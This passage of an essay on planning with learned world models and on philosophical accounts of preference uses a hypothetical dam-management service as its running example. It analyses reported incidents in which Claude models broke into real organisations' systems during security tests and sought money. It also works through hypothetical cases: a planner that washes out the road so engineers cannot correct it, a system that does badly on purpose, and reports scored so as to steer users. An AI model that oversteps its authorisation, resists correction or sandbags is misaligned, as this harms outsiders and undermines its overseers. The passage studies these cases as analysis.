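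MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search spends more effort on moves that a learned policy suggests are likely, so it tends to stay where the model is accurate. He and colleagues also speculate that the model contributes less by finding new plans than by helping the network represent values and policies. So training on the score removes one mismatch but leaves the errors on unfamiliar plans, which an unrestrained search would exploit. It is untested whether the range limits that Alrasheed and colleagues found also apply to value-equivalent models, and they call this a natural next step.

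A model trained to predict the score can miss outcomes that the score doesn't record. MuZero's games supply the true reward, but the dam has no such source. If the engineers train a value-equivalent model on the households' flood reports, no reports arrive while the bridge gauge is off. The model can then represent a flooded valley and a dry one as the same hidden state and still predict its training signal perfectly, unless something later in the record distinguishes them.

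A model like that lacks the state the engineers care about, and changing the score can't recover it. In TwoRoom, by contrast, the encoding contained the position, and a formula could extract it. The engineers could run the same check on the dam's model by fitting a simple formula from the model's states to a surveyor's record of which homes flooded in past storms, then testing it on storms they had held back. If the formula works on those storms, the information is there and the score should use it. A failed test would be weaker evidence, because the model might hold the information in a form that the formula can't extract.

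The experiments on learned models give little evidence of how often this happens, because He and colleagues chose games whose full state the agent can see, and every image in TwoRoom shows where the agent is. These tasks were a fair test of prediction and scoring, but a valley has blocked culverts and unregistered caravans, and cameras do not cover all of it.

### Planning again from real observations

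So far the planner has mostly chosen a whole plan from a single observation of the world. It can instead carry out the first step, observe the result, and replan from there. Engineers call this model predictive control. At the dam, the service would propose a schedule for the whole storm, the engineers would carry out the first hour, and the service would use the new gauge readings to propose a new schedule.

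Alrasheed and colleagues measured how much this helps. In one condition, the robot saw only the first image and afterwards planned from its own predicted states. In the other, it observed the real result after every step. Both tried to reach the same goal images on sixteen Meta-World tasks, with 20 episodes of each:

| Steps imagined in each plan | Pure imagination | Replanning from observations |
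|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 30% |
| 30 | 36% | 52% |

Replanning added 7 percentage points when the robot imagined five steps and 16 when it imagined thirty. The thirty-step plans took six times as much computation, but when Alrasheed and colleagues cut the number of candidates to make the computation equal, thirty steps with replanning still succeeded in 47% of episodes. The largest gain came from changing the target to intermediate goals taken from an expert's run of the same episode, which brought success to 76% with five-step plans and replanning. A robot on its own would not have an expert run to take these goals from.

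Observations also take computing time that could go into a wider search. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, planning once succeeded in 70 of 144 block-pushing episodes, while replanning with the same total amount of search succeeded in 52. In a maze, replanning did better. It reached 89.6% success while scoring 1,920 sequences per episode, compared with 77.1% for a single plan that scored 9,000.

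What replanning can repair depends on the cause of the failure, and so does the value of a better model:

| Cause | Example at the dam | Better prediction | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors where the search goes | The map shows five farmhouses where 60 homes stand | Repairs it, if the model improves on the plans the search finds | Corrects the present state but not the model |
| A score that misreads the model | Closeness to the normal river level five hours ahead | Doesn't repair it | Helps a little, and more if the forecasts reach the goal |
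| A model that never represented the state | Caravans that the model has no variable for | Doesn't repair it while the training data contain no trace of them | Doesn't repair it |

Replanning works best on errors that build up over time. If the hills are wetter than the service assumed, the river might be 30 centimetres above the forecast after six hours. The service can then raise its estimate of how wet the soil is and reduce the next release before the error grows over the rest of the storm. With a single plan, it would have kept basing releases on the original forecast.

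Replanning does much less to reduce model exploitation. Each hour the service again picks the best of 1,000 forecasts, and if the model hasn't changed, it may again pick a schedule that the model overrates, such as one that uses the side channel. A rising gauge in the channel or flood reports from residents of the estate might eventually expose the error, but by then the water would already be in their houses. A robot that misses a cube can try again, so success rates in simulators probably overstate how much replanning would help at a dam.

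If the score is bad, the service makes the same misjudgement whenever it replans, even though it starts from current, accurate information. The service that looks five hours ahead would check the river every hour before the storm, find it at its normal level, and recommend leaving the reservoir full each time.

A missing variable is even harder to repair from inside the system, because the model interprets every new observation using the variables it has. Suppose a resident of the caravan park texts the service to report a flood. If the model has a variable for homes there, it can raise the probability that they are under water, and the planner can change the next release. Without that variable, the model may treat the message as noise or as a sign that some other home has flooded, and the planner may send water to the caravans again in the next hour.

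## Whether steering real outcomes amounts to preferring them

Suppose the engineers give the service a variable for every caravan, a score computed correctly from its model, and accurate forecasts for the schedules it returns. Few homes now get wet in each storm, and an observer might say that the service wants homes to stay dry. The accuracy argument doesn't settle whether this is true, because the answer depends on what a preference is, and philosophers disagree about that.

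### Three accounts of preference

The most widely held theory of desire treats it as a disposition to act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). The simplest version implies that a person who tends to stutter wants to stutter, so defenders of the theory usually bring in beliefs. For example, Stalnaker's definition in *Inquiry* (1984) is that a person desires an outcome if they are inclined to do things that would help to produce it if all their beliefs were true.

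On this dispositional account, the service desires dry homes when it proposes using the side channel. Its map shows the diverted water flooding five farmhouses and nothing else, so when the engineers carry out the proposal, the service does what would keep homes dry if the map were right. The 60 wet homes show only that the service was misinformed. An inaccurate model can leave the desire unfulfilled, but the desire is still about homes.

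The definition may be too broad. *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), a blog post, describes an objection from the philosopher Graham Oddie. In it, a demon puts a chip in a man's brain that makes him turn on any radio he believes he can turn on. The man fits the definition, but it seems odd to say that he wants radios to be playing. Oddie holds that to desire something is for it to appear good to the person who desires it.

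Ruth Millikan and David Papineau tried to tighten the account by requiring that natural selection has given a desire the function of producing action. That rules out nervous habits, such as a tennis player's double-faulting because he believes he is about to. This requirement is hard to apply to the dam, because natural selection gave the service no functions, and if a designer's intention is enough, the demon's chip has a function too.

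The dispositional account also takes for granted what the service believes. J. T. Whyte (1990) developed an idea of Frank Ramsey's into success semantics, a theory that explains beliefs through successful action. On this theory, a state is the belief that the river is rising if, together with the agent's desires, it causes behaviour that would satisfy those desires if the river were rising. But this explains beliefs in terms of desires, which the dispositional account explains in terms of beliefs. The two together therefore can't settle whether a service that chooses the side channel wants dry homes or map entries that show them as dry.

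Whyte avoided the circularity by starting with basic desires. He took the object of a basic desire to be whatever makes the desire go away and strengthens the behaviour that led there. Imitation cherries can do that for someone who wants real ones, so he asked what would still satisfy her however sharp her senses became. For a service that learned from flood reports, the test would be whether receiving no reports still satisfied it once surveyors were checking every house. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't tell which changes improve an agent's perception without first knowing what the agent wants. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that problems remain even after later philosophers revised the theory.

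On a tracking account, a planner's preference is about homes to the extent that changes to real homes would change its plan. A printed table of schedules tracks nothing, and other systems can track one thing closely and another hardly at all. Among theories of desire, Fred Dretske's is the closest to this one. He held that desires determine which states of affairs drive reward-based learning, in which a good result strengthens the behaviour that came before it. Timothy Schroeder went further and identified desire with using representations of an outcome to drive such learning. On his view, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires.

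On an internal account, the service has no preferences. Its program compares numbers, and the label "homes flooded" means something only to the people who read it. John Searle defended the general view in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a man who understands no Chinese gives sensible answers by following rules for matching characters. If a programmer deleted one minus sign, the dam's service would use the same map and the same search to look for schedules that flood as many homes as possible. On this account, the preference belongs to whoever decided on the sign. A critic can reply that people's hunger is their own even though it came from natural selection and they did not choose it.

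### A chess engine that knows nothing of the room

A chess engine runs on a laptop beside a wooden board. Someone types in the opponent's moves and plays the engine's replies on the board. The engine's model of chess is perfect, because the rules fix which position follows each move. The engine has no model of the table, the opponent or the clock.

On Stalnaker's definition, the chess engine desires to win, since its moves would tend to lead to checkmate if the position in its memory were the real one. Its beliefs are only about the 64 squares, so it can't have desires about anything else, such as beating the person sitting opposite. If someone accidentally knocks a bishop off the board and nobody enters the change, the engine still wants to win but has a false belief about the bishop.

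On a tracking account, the engine's preference is about the typed record of the game, because changing the record changes its next move, while the fallen bishop has no effect. This hardly matters in chess, because people can play a whole game by post with no shared board, and the record is then all there is to the game. It does matter in a valley, because a file that lists homes as dry is no substitute for dry homes.

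A chess engine satisfies the accuracy premise better than any dam service could, because its model is never wrong about what a move does. Its only errors come from its search and from how it rates positions. Even so, it has at most preferences about chess. If an accurate model turns an objective into a preference about reality, it does so only for the part of reality that the model covers.

Someone who holds the internal account would point out that a user can set the same engine to look for the worst move in every position, as chess programs do for variants in which the aim is to lose. It would be strange to say that the engine's preference about winning had changed when the user had only changed a setting.

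### The dam service before and after it can learn

Now freeze the dam service's model on the day of installation. It still takes in rain and river readings, but its map of the valley and its rules for how water moves never change. A second copy starts with the same model and updates it from the results of the schedules that the engineers carry out. The two copies respond differently to events in the valley:

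| Change in the valley | Frozen model | Model updated from results |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier rain | New proposal | New proposal |
| 55 homes go up by the side channel | Same proposal | New proposal after the channel has flooded them |
| The town builds a wall that protects the estate | Same proposal | New proposal only if the engineers use the channel again |
| Families move into caravans that the model has no variable for | Same proposal | Same proposal |

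The frozen service diverts water into the side channel and floods 60 homes in the first storm, and it does the same in the tenth. On the dispositional account, it wants dry homes both times, because Stalnaker's definition covers a person's beliefs "whatever they are", whether or not experience could correct them. An engineer who diverted the water there after seeing the estate flood nine times would seem not to care about the people in it, because she could have learned from the earlier floods. The service couldn't learn, so its tenth mistake is no more evidence of indifference than its first.

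A tracking account separates the two cases more sharply. The frozen service's proposals change with the rain but not with the houses, so its preference concerns where water goes in relation to addresses on an old map. The updating service does better, by an amount that depends on how fast it learns. Suppose it forecasts the flooding from each schedule by averaging its original forecast with the results so far, and gives the original forecast the weight of four storms. It first forecasts that the side channel will flood 5 homes, but the channel actually floods 60. Over four storms the forecast rises to 16, 23, 29 and 32.5, so the estate floods four times before the forecast is worse than the 30 homes of the early release.

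The service also learns from only some of its mistakes. Suppose the town then builds a wall that would keep the estate and the farmhouses dry. The service now recommends the early release, and it gets results only for schedules that the engineers carry out, so it receives no data showing the wall's effect. It goes on flooding 30 homes in every storm when the side channel would flood none. Mistakes that make a schedule look too good get corrected after homes have flooded, while mistakes that make one look too bad can last forever. So even this service's preference tracks what happens to real homes only for the schedules that are carried out.

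Under Schroeder's theory, the updating service would not have desires either, because results change its forecasts but not its score. A service that recommended a type of schedule more often after a good result would have them. But that service would learn from the record of results, so if the record consisted of flood reports, the problem of the switched-off gauge would return.

The view that a planner's objective concerns only its internal model is somewhat harder to defend when the world updates that model. If the map is frozen, only the engineers connect the number in memory to the houses. Once an inspector's findings feed back into the model, water in a kitchen changes the number whether or not anyone reads it. Searle faced a similar objection about a robot with a camera, and replied that the camera just supplies more symbols. His reply is consistent, but it no longer helps anyone predict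 what the service will do, since the inspector's findings change its proposals whatever the symbols mean.

### Agents that took real systems for an exercise

Sometimes a system is mistaken about whether its actions have real consequences. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the models as acting on a "false belief" that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, and reported no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

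Taken at face value, this is another case of the side channel. If the belief had been true, nobody outside the exercise would have been harmed. On Stalnaker's definition, the models desired to complete an exercise, and they caused harm because they were mistaken about where the exercise ended.

In September, after a closer study, Anthropic withdrew part of that description. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. Its main concern was Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of that model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

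Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from saved points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. In restarts from just before the model committed to its harmful plan, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it reasoned that the system was, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every run, but in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

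These numbers are awkward for the dispositional account. It infers a desire from beliefs and actions together, so if the model comes to think the task is more likely to be real but acts the same way, a desire to complete a harmless exercise no longer fits. A desire to complete the task whether or not outsiders get hurt fits better, at least until the evidence is beyond doubt. But that conclusion assumes that the written reasoning shows what the model believes. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when Anthropic promised to keep the answer private. The desire we infer therefore depends on which answer we take to be the model's belief.

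A tracking account doesn't have to settle that question. Mythos 5's actions tracked what would complete the task, but hardly tracked whether the systems were real until somebody said outright that they were. The other models' actions tracked different things. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped by itself after recognising a real company's name, but in reruns from that moment it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictional one, and always stopped when its reasoning began with a statement that the company was real.

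The models were also probably not attached to the task. When Anthropic gave the research model an explicit way to end the exercise without penalty if something had broken, the model used it in every run within four steps of losing its target. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, that model tried to quit eight times before it went looking elsewhere. When Anthropic questioned it later, it described the machine it had attacked as a target built for the exercise 79% of the time and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise 21% of the time. It never said that the machine probably belonged to an outsider.

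This case is hardest for the internal account. The testers wanted the models to attack fictional machines, and what happened was against their wishes, so the testers' preferences can't explain it. Someone who holds the account could fairly call it a malfunction, like a thermostat overheating a house, but that doesn't predict that a reminder of the rules would work or for how long. Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time when the last message it had received told it to leave other systems alone, but it stopped 40% of the time when the same message had come three steps earlier.

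Anthropic was studying its own products and relied heavily on language models to classify the answers. It has engaged METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Nobody wrote down an objective for the Claude models to apply to predicted outcomes, as someone did for the dam service, so the incidents are a better test of the accounts of preference than of the argument about accurate models.

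### Tool AI and planning services

People already disagreed in 2012 about whether a system that proposes plans prefers anything. That year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on the dangers of advanced AI, arguing that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. *Tools versus agents* gives his definitions. Both programs calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the calculation to a person, including the likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well. A system asked to prevent human suffering might come up with killing everyone as well as curing every disease, but a person using a tool would see the plan before it was carried out.

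Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. He also sketched a program for a far more capable version. The program works much like the dam service but builds its utility function from the user's request.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that leaves the dangerous parts of the program unspecified. For instance, no program can check every possible action, so what it proposes depends on how it searches as well as on its utility function. He compared this with Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position within 20.

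He also worried about the step that reports the plan. If a person asks a chess computer why it chose a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. A planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could check that the protein would fold as predicted. Users would tire of taking answers on trust and would require plans to be understandable. The program would then be choosing what to tell them, and how it scored those explanations would begin to shape its reports.

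A reader of the original exchange gave the example of a man who asks how to get rid of his disease as cheaply as possible. The system reports, with 99.999% reliability, that he will die soon whatever he does. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Suppose the service at the dam scores its reports by how accurate the engineers' expectations turn out to be. It could tell them that the lower town is certain to flood. They would stop trying to save the town, it would flood, and the report would get a perfect score.

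Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to Karnofsky's program as he wrote it. That program scores actions and passes the best one to a fixed display routine, so a forecast of doom wouldn't raise its score. The objection applies to the version people would build next, when the reports prove too hard to follow. Both could be right about different programs, because the objection depends on whether the program scores the plan or the message.

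Stalnaker's definition of desire makes the same distinction. Suppose the engineers answer to a contrary mayor, who always orders the schedule at the bottom of the list, and the service's model includes this habit. The early release would flood 30 homes, the late one 50 and the side channel 60. A service that scores schedules by what would follow if someone carried them out lists them in that order, so the mayor orders the side channel and 60 homes flood. According to the service's own beliefs, reversing the list would have saved 30 of them. The service isn't disposed to do what would keep homes dry if its beliefs were true, so under the definition it doesn't desire dry homes. At most it desires a correct list. A service that scored its own messages by what would happen after the mayor read them would reverse the list, and would count as desiring dry homes.

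That gives Karnofsky the sense of "preference" he needs, in which a system shows a preference by acting to bring something about. A tool that ranks plans and ignores its own influence has no such preference about the valley, even though its program contains a utility function. The earlier conclusion that the service desires dry homes held only because the engineers always did what it proposed.

Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on a notion of preference. He wrote that he was handicapped by having to describe the program in language made for describing people, and that the problem is easier to see by looking at what the mathematics selects. He also doubted that software would naturally be built as tools. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because asking a person would not be worth it. He said he had not made much progress on stating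 precisely what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion.

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, widened Karnofsky's idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that highly capable AI could take the form of a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, including the task of developing new services. Such a collection could provide people with anything a single superhuman agent could, without having goals of its own for the long-term future. Some systems would propose plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose. Drexler accepted that somebody could build an agent with broad goals, but he argued that AI doesn't need such goals to be highly capable.

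Drexler can accept that each service has a preference in any of the three senses, as long as the preference concerns a limited task. The dam service may prefer a schedule that floods few homes in this storm and have no preference about next year's storms or who runs the control room. His argument depends much more on the range of outcomes a system's score covers than on whether the system cares about anything.

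### What follows from scoring outcomes

People who worry about AI systems with preferences usually expect three kinds of behaviour from them. They expect such systems to resist correction, to gather resources and to act without anyone asking. A planner that scores predicted outcomes needs something more before it does any of these, whichever account of preference is right:

| Behaviour | What the planner needs besides a score for outcomes |
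|---|---|
| Resisting correction | A score that extends past the correction, a model that foresees its effects, and a plan that can prevent it |
| Seeking resources | Plans that can obtain them, and a model in which they improve the score |
| Acting unasked | A surrounding program that runs the planner and carries out its answer without a request |

Suppose the service counts garden sheds as homes until the engineers correct it. By its present count, schedule A floods 30 buildings. Schedule B floods 33 and also washes out the road to the control room, which prevents the correction before the next storm. In that storm, the present count would be 25 if the service kept its rule and 40 if the rule were corrected, because the service would then let the sheds flood. If the service scores only the first storm, it recommends A. If it scores both, A totals 70 and B totals 58, so it recommends B,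 which cuts off its own engineers. The service uses the same map and rule in both cases, so its recommendation changes only because the second storm is included.

A score that covers future requests can give a system an incentive to hide its abilities. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a question-answering system with this incentive, because it does best when people ask it easy questions. The dam service would have the same incentive if its score were its average over all the storms the engineers gave it. It could do badly on a hard storm so that the staff would handle the next one. Scoring each schedule separately removes this incentive.

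The chess engine seeks resources only within the game. It captures pieces and takes control of the centre because those help it win. A faster processor would also help, but the engine never tries to get one because it can only choose chess moves. Similarly, the dam service can't ask for anything because its schedules consist of gate settings. If the engineers let its plans include requests to the council, and each pump saved four homes, it would request pumps until another one would save no more homes, because its objective counts homes and ignores the cost of pumps.

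Claude Mythos 5 went looking for money when its plan required a payment. Anthropic found no sign that the model wanted money for anything beyond the assigned task, or that it tried to conceal what it was doing. An open-ended task and access to places where money might be were enough to lead it to search for resources and involve outsiders.

A scoring rule does not itself start a program. Karnofsky's tool and agent differ in one step, and a programmer can turn the tool into the agent by replacing the instruction to report with an instruction to execute. Engineers might do so for good reasons, such as letting the gates respond to storms at night. They could also do it gradually. One service forecasts the rain, another proposes a schedule, a third checks it, and a timer sends approved schedules to the gates unless somebody objects within an hour. Each service has a bounded task of the kind Drexler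 described, but if nobody is in the control room one night, the four together release water without anyone requesting it.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* claims that every agent that reasons about the consequences of its actions is dangerous, since nobody knows how the world really works. This is true of the dam in a modest sense, because the frozen service floods the estate in every storm. But the service doesn't resist correction, seek resources or act unasked. The danger to residents comes from a wrong map and from engineers who follow the top of the list, and it would be the same if the service had no preferences.
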